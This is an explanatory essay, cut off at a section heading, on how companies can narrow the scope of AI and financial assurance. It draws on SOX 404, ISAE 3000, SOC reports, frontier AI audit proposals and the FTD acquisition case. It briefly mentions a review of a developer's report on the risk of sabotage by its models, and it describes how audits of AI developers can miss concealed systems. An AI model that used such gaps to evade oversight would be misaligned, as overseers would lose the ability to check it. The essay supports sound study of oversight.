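# Gaming the scope of AI assurance through exclusions and boundaries

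## What an assurance report covers and who decides

Assurance is an examination of a claim against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. A company that builds or uses AI may buy assurance to show customers, investors or regulators that its systems are safe. A hypothetical lender has two AI systems. One is a chatbot that answers questions about fees and opening hours. The other screens loan applications and rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones with the same income and repayment record. The lender hires an assessor to examine only the chatbot. The assessor tests it thoroughly, finds nothing wrong and issues a report without reservations. The lender then announces on its website that an independent firm has assured its AI.

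Everything in the assessor's report is true, but the report covers only the lender's chatbot. A 60-year-old who reads the announcement before applying for a loan learns nothing about the system that will reject the application. The lender may have intended this, or it may have started with the chatbot because it was easier to test.

### The parties, the criteria and the scope

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for this. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's internal controls or environmental programmes. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party (here, the lender) answers for the thing under examination. The practitioner (the assessor) examines it. The intended users (the readers)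 are the people the practitioner expects to use the report.

The engaging party is whoever hires the assessor. It can be a legislature or the report's readers, but it is usually the company. *Don't dismiss ISAE 3000* (Lumsdon-Taylor, 2025) describes an assurance engagement as a company paying an independent expert for comfort on one of its own statements. The lender is therefore both the party under examination and the customer. The loan applicant may not be included at all, because when an assessor cannot identify everyone who will read a report, the standard allows the intended users to be limited to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. The lender's investors would probably be included.

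The assessor's independence from the company is a separate matter. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts, calls a company that checks itself "first-party", an assessor with a contract with the company "second-party", and an assessor without one "third-party". On these definitions the lender's "independent firm" is a second party, although the paper concedes that the line between second and third parties blurs in practice.

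Criteria are the benchmarks that the assessor applies, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers from the chatbot. ISAE 3000 requires them to be complete, which means they omit no relevant factor that could affect a reader's decision. This protects readers less than it seems to, because the assessor judges completeness relative to the chosen subject, and criteria for a chatbot can be complete without covering loans.

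The scope is the entities, systems, uses, risks and period that the conclusion covers, so choosing the subject is part of setting the scope. An exclusion is something outside the scope that a reader could reasonably expect the conclusion to cover. The lender's office lifts are outside the scope but are not an exclusion, because no reader would expect a statement about AI to cover them.

### Refused evidence and missing systems

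Suppose the assessor asks for a month of chatbot conversations and the lender refuses to hand them over. This is a scope limitation, a restriction that stops an assessor from examining something inside the agreed scope, and accountants treat it severely. The rule for audits of internal control at US listed companies is in *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. An auditor who meets such a restriction should either withdraw or disclaim, which means stating that they express no opinion. A disclaimer has to give the substantive reasons for it and omit the tests the auditor performed, because listing them might overshadow the missing opinion. The auditor then tells management and the company's audit committee in writing that the audit cannot be satisfactorily completed.

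Now suppose that the lender never put the loan model into the engagement. The assessor requests nothing about it, so the lender has nothing to refuse and gets a clean opinion, one with no reservation about what the assessor examined. A company can therefore face public consequences for withholding evidence about a system inside the scope, but may face none for keeping the whole system out.

US rules on internal control reduce the asymmetry somewhat. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets management leave certain entities, notably newly acquired businesses, out of its assessment, and the PCAOB standard lets the auditor leave out the same ones without affecting the opinion. The auditor should still evaluate whether the exclusion meets the SEC's conditions and disclose it, so a careful reader can find it.

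Under ISAE 3000, much more depends on the assessor's judgement and on timing. The assessor must decline the work if the client's restrictions would lead to a disclaimer. Excluding the loan model would not lead to one, because the assessor can still reach a conclusion about the chatbot. It is easiest for the client to exclude an awkward system before anyone signs, because after accepting the work the assessor may not agree to change the terms without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence already gathered.

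The standard deals with selective subjects in its explanatory material. An assessor engaged on one part of a larger whole may consider whether there are "more significant programs with less favorable outcomes" that the company is not reporting on. The assessor may also consider why the client wants something excluded, and whether the client means to use the assessor's name inappropriately. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, however, binding requirements use the word "shall", and explanatory material imposes no requirement of its own. The binding requirement is a general test of whether the engagement has a rational purpose. A conscientious assessor could refuse the lender on that ground, but the lender could then look for an assessor who would accept.

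### Four kinds of document

SOX 404 reports are named after the section of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that requires them. Management reports each year on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that a company uses to keep its financial statements reliable. At larger companies the auditor reports as well. The company pays the auditor but has limited room to choose the subject, because the law requires the report to cover the company's financial reporting as a whole. The auditor decides which sites and business units to test, based on the risk of a material misstatement, an error large or important enough to change the decision of someone reading the accounts.

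A SOC report is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a payroll processor or a cloud host. SOC 1 covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 covers security and related criteria. The service provider pays for the report and chooses which of its systems it describes, while the readers are its customers and their auditors. The provider can also name a supplier in the report but leave that supplier's controls untested, which accountants call the carve-out method. An auditor who wants to rely on a SOC report under AS 2201 has to check which applications and which period it covered. The report provides evidence that the controls worked only if it includes tests of whether they did.

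ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation sets the boundary of its own management system and pays a certification body to check what falls within it.

The newest documents are the risk reports of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose AI models. In such a report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is under control, and it sometimes asks outsiders to review the argument. METR, an independent research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The developer chooses what the report is about and whom to invite, but who pays for the review varies. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits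 of these companies, evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The contracts are mostly confidential, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Abstraction errors

The loan applicant is likely to make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole. The applicant can make this error even when the auditor's finding about the part is correct. The Brundage proposal concerns only frontier developers, not companies that use other people's models, as the lender may do, but the reasoning extends to those companies fairly easily.

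They describe four ways this happens. They call the lender's case portfolio blindness. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can establish that the flagship is well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere. In configuration drift, the auditor examines the right system, but the system later changes. The underlying model may stay the same while the company switches on a new tool, relaxes a filter or starts routing some users to another model.

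Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm as part of an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out long chains of actions with other software. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low. The remaining form is a boundary mismatch in security, where a company guards its public interface well but its training computers badly. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the safeguards that the auditor judged to be good. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

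From this they conclude that auditors should take the company as the main unit of analysis. The lead auditor would combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware (how much there is and what the company uses it for), and governance (who makes safety decisions and under what incentives). Hardware matters because a large unexplained use of computing power may point to an undisclosed model. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar position for a different reason. They argued for auditing the whole development process because some defects, such as deliberately corrupted training data, can be impossible to see in the finished model.

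Brundage and colleagues explain persuasively how audits of single systems can mislead, but their case is weaker on how often this happens. They assert that abstraction errors are not rare, and support this with mechanisms and examples rather than a count.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditing a whole company takes a lot of work, so the same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how strong a conclusion an audit can support.

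| Level | Typical length | What the auditor covers | What can escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested through its ordinary programming interface, plus some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems and wider company practices, with deeper access and staff interviews | Problems in unsampled areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
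| AAL-3, high | Several years | In principle everything the company does, with full access to its models | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with technical checks that hold up even if the company is trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The authors consider their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and they counted METR's review of the sabotage report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practicable by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all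 frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge.

That minimum is modest. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust, and people in some other fields would not call this an audit. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The reader learns very little from this about the company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing besides developing that one system.

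These levels also differ from those accountants use. ISAE 3000 distinguishes reasonable assurance, in which the assessor gives an outright opinion, from limited assurance, in which the assessor does less work and reports only whether anything came up to suggest a material misstatement. Both describe confidence in a conclusion about a subject that the parties have already fixed, so a company can buy reasonable assurance on something very small. In the AAL scheme, higher levels require both more confidence and a broader scope. Ten years of exhaustive work on the lender's chatbot would not amount to AAL-3, because most of the company would still be outside the scope. This helps readers who are worried about exclusions, provided that the auditor states the level and they know what it means.

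### Honest reasons for a narrow scope

Given the cost estimates, one innocent explanation for narrow scopes is that each step up takes more of the auditor's and the company's time. Frequent model releases add to the burden. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so findings about any one model soon become dated.

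Their comparison of audit types suggests that cost is not the whole explanation, though. They rate audits of models as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the fastest to go out of date. They rate audits of governance as the cheapest and most durable, with audits of the surrounding technical systems in between. Yet when they wrote, outside assurance at frontier developers consisted largely of model tests and security certificates, with little evidence that it reached company-wide governance. If cost were the main obstacle, one would expect more assurance of governance. Model tests may be more common because they bear most directly on dangerous capabilities and because many developers already have arrangements for them. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements.

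Confidentiality concerns are harder to dismiss. To examine a frontier developer closely, an auditor may need model weights, training data and descriptions of security measures, which a rival or hostile state would like to have. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest using arrangements from other industries, such as the "clean rooms" where a few people study a company's secrets under strict rules before a merger. Some newer technical solutions exist mainly as trials. The non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the assessor's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

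Sometimes nobody knows how to do the wider examination. Groves and colleagues found a fragmented and largely ad hoc field, whose practitioners broadly agreed on the expertise an assessor needs but disagreed on how to apply it. Some of the people they interviewed wanted technical standards to settle what an assessor should cover, while others complained that standards in practice limit the process and its results. Manheim and colleagues argue that issuing fixed standards is harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and the technology changes faster than they do. They cite ChatGPT, which in under a year gained new underlying models and the ability to take in and produce images. Under ISAE 3000, if suitable criteria exist for only one part of a subject, an assessor may examine that part on its own, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole.

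### Gaming, honest narrowing and oversight

The lender's announcement could have come about in three ways. In scope gaming, a company draws the scope to obtain a favourable conclusion and lets readers think the conclusion covers more than it does. The lender's managers may have suspected that the loan model would fail, left it out, and advertised "assured AI" anyway. In honest narrowing, a company limits the scope because of cost, confidentiality or the lack of a method. Perhaps the lender could afford only one examination that year, or the firm that supplied the loan model would not open it to inspection. In an oversight, nobody decides to leave the model out. The loan department may have bought it as part of a larger software package, and nobody who drew up the engagement knew it was there.

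In all three cases, the applicant reads the same words, meets the same model and is equally exposed. Outsiders can seldom tell the cases apart, because the documents can be identical and the motives can mix. A company may leave something out one year because it lacks money, then keep it out the next because the omission has proved convenient. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors, often without meaning to, examine what is easiest to read rather than what carries the most risk.

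Motive still matters for some purposes. A regulator will want to punish a company that games the scope, but not one that narrows it because of a tight budget. Motive also affects what is likely to lie outside the scope. A company gaming the scope will tend to leave out its worst system, while a company short of money may leave out a good one.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to describe its exclusions and give the reason for each, such as lack of resources or denial of access. In the lender's case, this would help the applicant if the managers had left a system out to game the audit or because they lacked funds. It would not help if they had overlooked the system, because they could not list one they did not know about. To prevent that, the lender would first need an inventory of the AI it uses.

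## Leaving out subsidiaries, acquisitions and small units

Auditors of financial controls start with something close to the inventory the lender needs. A listed company publishes consolidated accounts, which combine the parent and the companies it controls as if they were a single business. The totals include a subsidiary's sales and debts even if it is tiny, foreign or chaotic. Readers can therefore ask how much of the whole the auditor left untested, and US rules sometimes require the company to tell them.

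Even so, a report on a company's controls can leave out a large part of the company. Small units can be left out one at a time, and newly bought businesses can be left out under an official exemption.

### From the accounts to the controls

Under the PCAOB standard AS 2201, the auditor builds the scope of a SOX 404 audit from the top down. The auditor starts with materiality and must approach it the same way for the controls as for the accounts.

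The auditor then picks out the significant accounts, such as revenue or inventory, that could reasonably contain a material misstatement, either alone or together with others. The auditor must consider each account's size, complexity, exposure to fraud, dealings with related parties and changes since the previous year, without regard to the company's controls. Management cannot keep inventory out of the audit by saying that the warehouses are well run, because the audit is meant to check whether they are.

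For each significant account, the auditor works out what could go wrong. Revenue might include sales that never took place, or omit some that did. Inventory might exist but be worth less than the company says.

The auditor identifies significant accounts from the consolidated figures before choosing which sites to visit, and so cannot leave out a division before considering whether its kind of revenue matters to the whole group. The auditor then gives each location attention in proportion to its risk. At a risky site, the auditor tests controls over the specific risks there. At a safer one, the auditor may first check whether company-wide controls, such as a head-office review of every division's monthly results, provide enough evidence. The auditor should also vary the testing at different sites from year to year, so that local managers find it harder to predict when they will escape attention.

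The auditor selects controls last and tests only those that adequately address the risks already identified. Management makes its own assessment in parallel, and the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) gives it a good deal of freedom. If a single head-office control adequately addresses the risk of misstated interest expense, management need not look for others. If two controls adequately address the same risk, management may choose the one that is easier to gather evidence about. The guidance contains no checklist, and it allows management and the auditor to test in different ways.

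A stock count at a warehouse in Portugal could go untested because inventory is not a significant account, because the warehouse is low-risk, or because a control at head office seems to be enough. All of these can be good reasons, but they are also judgements, and two competent people could scope the same company differently without either doing anything wrong.

### How small units add up

Excluding every unit below a certain share of revenue limits the size of each omission but not the total. Suppose a company earns 52% of its revenue in its main business and 4% in each of twelve subsidiaries. If testing covers only units with at least 5% of revenue, it leaves out all twelve subsidiaries, which together bring in 48%. In a group made up of 25 subsidiaries with 4% each, no unit would be tested.

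The 5% figure is an illustration, and the PCAOB standard sets no such percentage. The standard lets the auditor leave out a unit only if the unit presents no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement "individually or when aggregated with others". The SEC guidance uses similar words about the risks management must identify. If the company in the example applied its 5% limit to all the omitted units together, it could leave out only one subsidiary, and the untested share would fall from 48% to 4%.

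Small errors can add up to a large one when a shared cause pushes them in the same direction. Say the company has revenue of $1 billion, each of the twelve subsidiaries brings in $40 million, and an error of $5 million would be material for the group. Each subsidiary misstates its revenue by 2%, or $800,000, which is far below the material amount. If all twelve overstate their revenue, perhaps because they use the same faulty billing software or because the same bonus scheme rewards early booking of sales, the total error is $9.6 million, almost twice the material amount. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, they largely cancel out. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the number of units, which gives $800,000 × √12, or about $2.8 million.

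The two situations look identical from inside any one subsidiary. Telling them apart requires checking what the subsidiaries have in common, and a unit-by-unit cut-off gives nobody a reason to check. The 48% somewhat overstates the problem, though, because head-office controls that the auditor tested may also cover the subsidiaries.

A unit that is small when the company plans its assessment can also become large by the date the conclusion applies to. COSO (2014), the committee behind a widely recognised internal control framework, gives the example of Division C, a small but growing division where management had kept financial controls light to avoid stifling its entrepreneurial character. During the year, the division grew to account for a significant part of the organisation's revenue, but nobody added the controls it now needed.

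COSO treats this as two material weaknesses, flaws serious enough that a material misstatement could reasonably go undetected. One is the missing controls over the division's revenue. The other is the company's failure to notice the change in the division's importance in its risk assessment, which COSO identifies as a contributing cause. Management then has to conclude that the whole system of internal control is ineffective, even though nobody knows of an actual error in the accounts.

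Nobody hid Division C in this example. Light scrutiny may have been sensible at first, but failing to reassess it later was a mistake, which makes this an oversight in the sense used earlier. COSO wrote the example for teaching, so it shows how a unit can outgrow its controls, but not how often this happens.

### The exemption for newly bought businesses

SEC staff expect management's report to cover controls at every entity in the consolidated accounts, with an exception for acquisitions. The exception comes from the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2007), a list of answers to frequently asked questions. The answers are the staff's views, which the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved.

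SEC staff accept that a company may not have time to assess a newly bought business before the date of its annual assessment. In that case they do not object if management leaves the business out, provided that the report identifies it and indicates how significant it is to the consolidated accounts. Steven Jacobs, an associate chief accountant at the SEC, stressed that companies need to use judgement in applying the exemption (Hamilton, 2008). The staff's answer sets no limit on the size of the business and does not require management to explain why there was too little time.

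Management may leave an acquired business out of the assessment for at most one year after the purchase, and from at most one annual report. Readers can still wait about two years for an assessment that covers the business. If a company's year ends on 31 December and it buys a business on 15 January 2025, the business can stay out of the assessment dated 31 December 2025. The first assessment that has to include it is dated 31 December 2026, which readers would see in early 2027.

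The auditor must normally include any business the company bought on or before the assessment date, but may follow management's exclusion without reporting a scope limitation. An auditor who thinks management has described the exclusion badly must raise this with management and the audit committee. If they do not respond properly, the PCAOB requires the auditor to add a paragraph to the report explaining what is wrong with the description.

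The exemption affects only the report on controls. The assets, debts and sales of the acquired business still go into the consolidated accounts, and the auditor still gives an opinion on those accounts. The company must also disclose any material change the purchase makes to its own controls. Investors therefore get audited numbers for the new business, but for up to a year they get no conclusion about the processes that produced the numbers.

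### Partly owned companies

A company with a large minority stake in another business usually accounts for the stake by the equity method. It records the value of the stake and its share of the profit or loss, but does not add the other business's sales and debts to its own. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor examines the investor's controls over these entries, but ordinarily does not examine controls at the other business (the investee).

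If the investee invents sales, the investor's accounts will be wrong even if every control at the investor works. As a partial remedy, the SEC staff suggest that the investor require audited accounts from the investee at least once a year. They add that the investor is also free to evaluate the investee's controls directly, and that this may sometimes be the most effective approach.

A business can move from one of these categories to the other. The Practising Law Institute's *ICFR Reporting and Acquisitions* (2024) describes how the frozen-potato company Lamb Weston took over LW EMEA on 28 February 2023. Lamb Weston had previously accounted for it by the equity method, so LW EMEA's controls would ordinarily have been outside Lamb Weston's assessment. After the purchase, Lamb Weston used the acquisition exemption to leave LW EMEA out of its assessment dated 28 May 2023. Both treatments follow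 the rules, and Lamb Weston disclosed the exclusion.

Lamb Weston said that LW EMEA accounted for 7% of consolidated sales and 30% of consolidated assets. The figures differ so much partly because the accounts included LW EMEA's full balance sheet but only three months of its sales. At that rate, a full year of LW EMEA's sales would have been roughly 23% of the total. A company that disclosed only the sales figure would satisfy a casual reader but give a poor idea of what it had left out.

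The SEC staff ask for more disclosure when a company has to consolidate certain entities that existed before 15 December 2003 and that it has no power to inspect. Management has to say that it did not evaluate these entities' controls and that its conclusion does not extend to them, and give key subtotals, such as their assets, revenue and net income. This leaves less room for misunderstanding than only requiring management to indicate how significant an acquisition is.

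### What happened after companies used the exemption

Because the exemption is optional, researchers can compare companies that left out a recent acquisition with companies that included one. *Costs and benefits of internal control audits* (Kravet, McVay and Weber, 2018) makes this comparison for buyers whose auditors had to report on internal control and whose targets were worth at least 20% of the buyer's stock-market value.

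Managers were more likely to use the exemption when including the new business would have cost more, as with larger deals and deals late in the year. Companies that used it went on to have lower returns on their assets, and were more likely to restate their accounts, which means publishing corrected past figures, and to write down goodwill. Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, such as brands and buildings, net of its debts. A write-down, or impairment, records that the business is worth less than the buyer's books show.

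The same researchers measured abnormal share returns, the difference between how a share performed and how it should have performed given market movements. *How to Predict Which Acquisitions Will Fail and Generate Negative Stock Returns*, a summary by Audit Analytics, whose data they used, gives an abnormal return of −0.8% when a company disclosed that it had used the exemption. This disclosure usually came months after investors had learned of the acquisition. The abnormal return was −8.8% over the next two years and −12% over three. Kravet and colleagues infer that investors dislike the exemption but at first react too little. The three-year figure is less secure than the first one, because long-term returns depend heavily on the benchmark researchers choose.

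They also tested whether managers use the exemption to shield value-destroying deals from scrutiny, and found "only modest evidence" that they do. Most of the pattern is consistent with managers trying to save money and effort.

Carnes, Christensen and Lamoreaux (2019), in *Investor Demand for Internal Control Audits of Large US Companies*, asked whether investors value these audits. This is hard to answer directly because the law imposed the audits on all the larger companies at once, leaving no comparison group, but the exemption gives some companies a choice. According to CFO magazine, the researchers analysed 1,803 acquisitions by 925 companies over nine years. Every buyer had a Big Four auditor and bought the whole target. Targets could be as small as 1% of the buyer's market value, much smaller than in the other study, but each was large enough that it would have needed an audit of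 its own controls if it had been an independent listed company.

On the day the annual report revealed the exclusion, the buyer's shares did worse than those of companies that had included their acquisitions. The gap was up to 0.44 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, or up to $44 million for a company worth $10 billion. It was larger when the company had excluded more of its operations, when investors already had less certain information about the company, and when the deal took place in the first half of the financial year, which makes lack of time a less convincing reason for the exclusion. Like the other team, Carnes and colleagues found more restatements afterwards among companies that used the exemption.

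### Whether the exclusion causes the harm

These studies compare companies that made different choices, and the choices were not random. A larger acquisition usually brings more goodwill that could be written down later, and it may be harder to merge with the existing business. Some of these deals would have turned out badly even if the auditor had tested every control immediately after the purchase. Researchers can adjust for a deal's size and date, but it is much harder to adjust for what managers privately know or suspect, such as that the new subsidiary's accounts are unreliable.

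Differences in governance could also explain part of the pattern. Sterin (2020), in *The Influence of Audit Committee Expertise on Firms' Internal Controls*, found that, in mergers, industry and legal expertise on the audit committee reduced misstatements partly through the integration of the target's controls. This suggests that including the target helps. But a company with an expert audit committee probably does many other things well, and some of those may prevent errors too.

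There is reason to think that the exclusion itself does some harm. A company that finds an error before it publishes its accounts can correct the figure, but if it finds the same error a year later, it has to restate. Postponing the first examination of an acquired business can therefore increase the number of restatements even if the number of errors stays the same. This fits the interpretation that Kravet and colleagues prefer, that examining the controls helps companies find and fix problems in time. The argument works less well for goodwill. Testing the controls over a subsidiary's invoices does not improve its sales, though it may reveal sooner that they are poor.

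Anyone who wants to abolish the exemption needs to know whether it contributes to the failure of deals or merely marks deals that would have failed anyway. If it merely marks them, compulsory testing would add costs and prevent little. Investors need the answer less, because the exclusion is informative either way. It is still weak evidence about any single company. Audit Analytics found that about a tenth of the audited SOX 404 reports for 2017 mentioned the exemption, and an average difference in returns does not show which of those companies would disappoint.

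Motive is also hard to establish. Managers who want to avoid scrutiny have good reason to choose deals for which the exemption looks justified, so their behaviour would be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-saving. The researchers found modest evidence of avoidance, and there may be somewhat more than they could detect, but their findings do not support the idea that gaming is the usual explanation.

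### FTD and Provide Commerce

The flower-delivery company FTD shows how much the exemption can leave out. It agreed to buy Provide Commerce, the owner of the ProFlowers brand, in July 2014 and completed the purchase on 31 December, the date of its annual assessment of controls. In FTD's *Form 10-K* for 2014, its annual report to the SEC, management concluded that internal control over financial reporting was effective. Management disclosed in the next paragraph that the assessment excluded Provide Commerce, which held about 52% of FTD's consolidated assets, or about $700 million of $1.35 billion.

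FTD also disclosed three material weaknesses that Provide Commerce's outside auditor had identified in connection with the 2013 accounts. The accounting department had no expert on technical accounting rules. It also had too few qualified staff to review each other's work properly. Finally, Provide Commerce had not restricted access to its computer systems to the right people, which cast doubt on the reports those systems produced.

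A company cannot call its controls effective if it has even one material weakness. If FTD had included Provide Commerce and found that the same weaknesses remained and were material to the combined company, it would have had to report that its controls were ineffective. The exemption may well have changed FTD's overall conclusion.

It is hard to call this scope gaming, though. FTD had owned the business for less than a day, so it had about as good a case for the exemption as a company could have. It named the business, gave its size and listed its known faults, and Audit Analytics says companies do not commonly disclose such faults. Only an investor who stopped reading at the word "effective" would have been misled.

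The report also lacked an outside opinion on controls. FTD was an "emerging growth company", a category of newer listed companies that US law excuses from this part of the audit. Its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, gave a clean opinion on the 2014 accounts but said it expressed no opinion on the controls. The only conclusion that the controls worked came from management, and it covered only half of FTD's assets.

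FTD wrote down its goodwill by $85.0 million in the last quarter of 2015 and by another $84.0 million a year later. Both write-downs concerned Provide Commerce, according to FloralDaily's *Lower year on year revenue for FTD*, and were the main reason for FTD's losses in those quarters. The two total $169 million, well over half of the roughly $290 million by which FTD's total goodwill had grown in the year of the purchase. The table adds the later accounting errors, most of them from Audit Analytics' account of the case, and shows which part of the company they concerned.

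| When it became public | What happened | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Goodwill write-down of $85.0 million for 2015 | Provide Commerce |
| March 2017 | Goodwill write-down of $84.0 million for 2016 | Provide Commerce |
| March 2017 | Restatement back to 2014 for errors in cross-border taxes, which cut total net income by about $15 million, and a related material weakness | Older businesses for any error in 2014 profit, unclear for later years |
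| February 2018 | Correction of a $23 million error in goodwill write-downs for the third quarter of 2017 | $21.2 million in the older Consumer business, $1.8 million in Provide Commerce |
| June 2019 | Bankruptcy filing | Whole company |

FTD's write-downs fit the academic findings, but its accounting errors fit less well than Audit Analytics suggests. FTD bought Provide Commerce on the last day of 2014 and included none of its results in that year's profit. Any error in the 2014 profit must therefore have come from the older businesses, whose controls management had examined and declared effective. In the 2018 correction, more than nine-tenths of the amount concerned the Consumer business, which FTD had reported as a separate segment since before the purchase, so most of that error was outside the excluded half of the company.

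The bankruptcy had several causes. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that FTD had $217.7 million of debt due in September 2019 and had not found a way to repay it. CFO reported that Scott Levin, the chief executive, told the court that the planned integration of ProFlowers with the older brands never happened. ProFlowers then badly missed its Mother's Day forecasts, and online competitors were pressuring the whole company. Testing the controls at the end of 2014 might have exposed unreliable records earlier but would not have solved these problems.

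The FTD case does not confirm the 2018 study either. Kravet and colleagues included only companies whose auditors reported on internal control, so FTD fell outside the population they studied. Audit Analytics also chose the case after the outcome was known. The case does show that the rules allow a company to report effective controls while leaving out more than half of its assets.

### Acquired models and joint ventures

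The rules and studies on acquisitions concern financial controls. SOX 404 does not require anyone to check whether a loan model discriminates or whether criminals could misuse a chatbot, and neither study measured such things. Applying their lessons to AI is an analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has now included its own loan model in its assurance, and then buys a smaller lender with a different loan model. The assessor has no time to examine the acquired model before the annual report is due, so the lender leaves it out. Under terms like the SEC staff's, the lender would have to name the acquired model, say how significant it is (perhaps by giving the share of applications it handles) and include it the following year. In a voluntary engagement, the lender and its assessor would have to agree on such terms themselves.

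A year is also a long time to exclude an acquired AI system. The model may reject applicants from the first day under its new owner. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between frontier developers' major releases at roughly 110 days, or about three releases a year. A developer that adopted the SEC's time limit could therefore buy a start-up and release three generations of its models while still describing the exclusion as temporary.

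The problem of small units adding up carries over quite well to AI. Suppose a bank has twelve subsidiaries, each with its own tool for screening loan applications. Each tool handles 4% of the bank's applicants, so the bank considers it too small to examine. If all twelve tools run on the same underlying model, a bias in that model can affect 48% of applicants in the same direction, just as the shared billing software inflated revenue in every subsidiary. The tools may have different names, suppliers and managers, so nobody will notice the connection without asking which model each one uses.

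The financial audit concept of materiality works poorly for AI assurance. Subsidiaries' finances can be added up in one currency, and a unit with 1% of revenue can usually do only limited damage to the accounts, although fraud can make it worse. AI risks have no comparable total. A small start-up with hardly any customers may own the group's best model at finding ways to break into computer systems, so a cut-off by revenue or number of users could leave out the system that most needs examining. Financial auditors do not rely on size alone, and an AI assessor would have even less reason to.

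Suppose a developer owns 40% of a joint venture that runs a copy of the developer's model in another country. If assurance followed the equity method used in accounting, it would cover what the developer knows and reports about the joint venture, but not the safeguards there. That boundary is defensible in accounting because an investor's loss is often limited to roughly the value of its stake. But someone who removes the safeguards from the joint venture's copy can do as much damage with it as with the developer's own, however small the developer's stake.

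For AI, then, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around everyone who can run or change the model than around the companies in which the developer owns shares. If the developer has no right to inspect the joint venture, it could follow the SEC staff's approach to entities that a company cannot examine. It would state that it has not evaluated the joint venture's safeguards, that its conclusion does not cover them, and how widely the joint venture uses the model.

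### Which companies a safety framework binds

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply before they develop or release more capable models. These frameworks typically promise what "we" will do. Lawyers who draft securities filings define this word more carefully. For example, FTD began its 2014 annual report by defining "we" as FTD Companies, Inc. and its consolidated subsidiaries, unless the context required otherwise.

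If a safety framework doesn't define "we", the word could mean the company named on the cover, every company in the same group, or even partners that have a copy of the model. The law generally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate persons. A parent can order a subsidiary that it controls to follow the framework, but publishing the framework does not automatically bind the subsidiary, and the parent may be unable to give orders to a joint venture. In a large group, one company might train the models, another might hold the weights, and a third might sell access to customers. A framework that only the first company has adopted may cover little of the security at the second. Laws that apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power raise a related question about which companies to count together.

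The proposal by Brundage and colleagues to audit whole companies also leaves open whether the auditor should follow a model into a subsidiary, a recent acquisition or an affiliate.

Even a clear definition of "we" may not show what a particular conclusion covers. By the time FTD published its 2014 report, Provide Commerce was a consolidated subsidiary and so part of "we", but management's conclusion about controls excluded it. A developer could write a framework that covers all its subsidiaries and then publish a risk report that covers only the parent's models. Readers therefore need to check both the definition and the scope of each conclusion.

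A developer could avoid this confusion by attaching a short list to its framework and to each risk report. The list would name the companies that the document covers, and any acquired or affiliated businesses that have their own models but are not yet covered. For each business not yet covered, the developer would describe the models and their uses, and give the date by which the framework will apply. Accounting practice suggests that such disclosures are easy to produce, since Lamb Weston named its excluded business and stated its size in one sentence. However, a time limit that suits annual accounts would be too long for models that change every few months.

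## Leaving out outsourced work

A company can list all its subsidiaries and still leave out much of the work behind its products, because other companies do that work. Suppose the lender from the earlier example buys the chatbot that answers questions about fees from a software company, which rents its computers from a cloud host. When the lender asks whether its customers' conversations are safe, the software company hands over a clean SOC 2 report. But some of the controls that protect those conversations, such as the locks on the data centre, belong to the host.

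In SOC reports, the host is called a subservice organisation, a supplier that performs part of the service the report covers. The software company can include the host's controls in the examination or leave them out.

### The carve-out and inclusive methods

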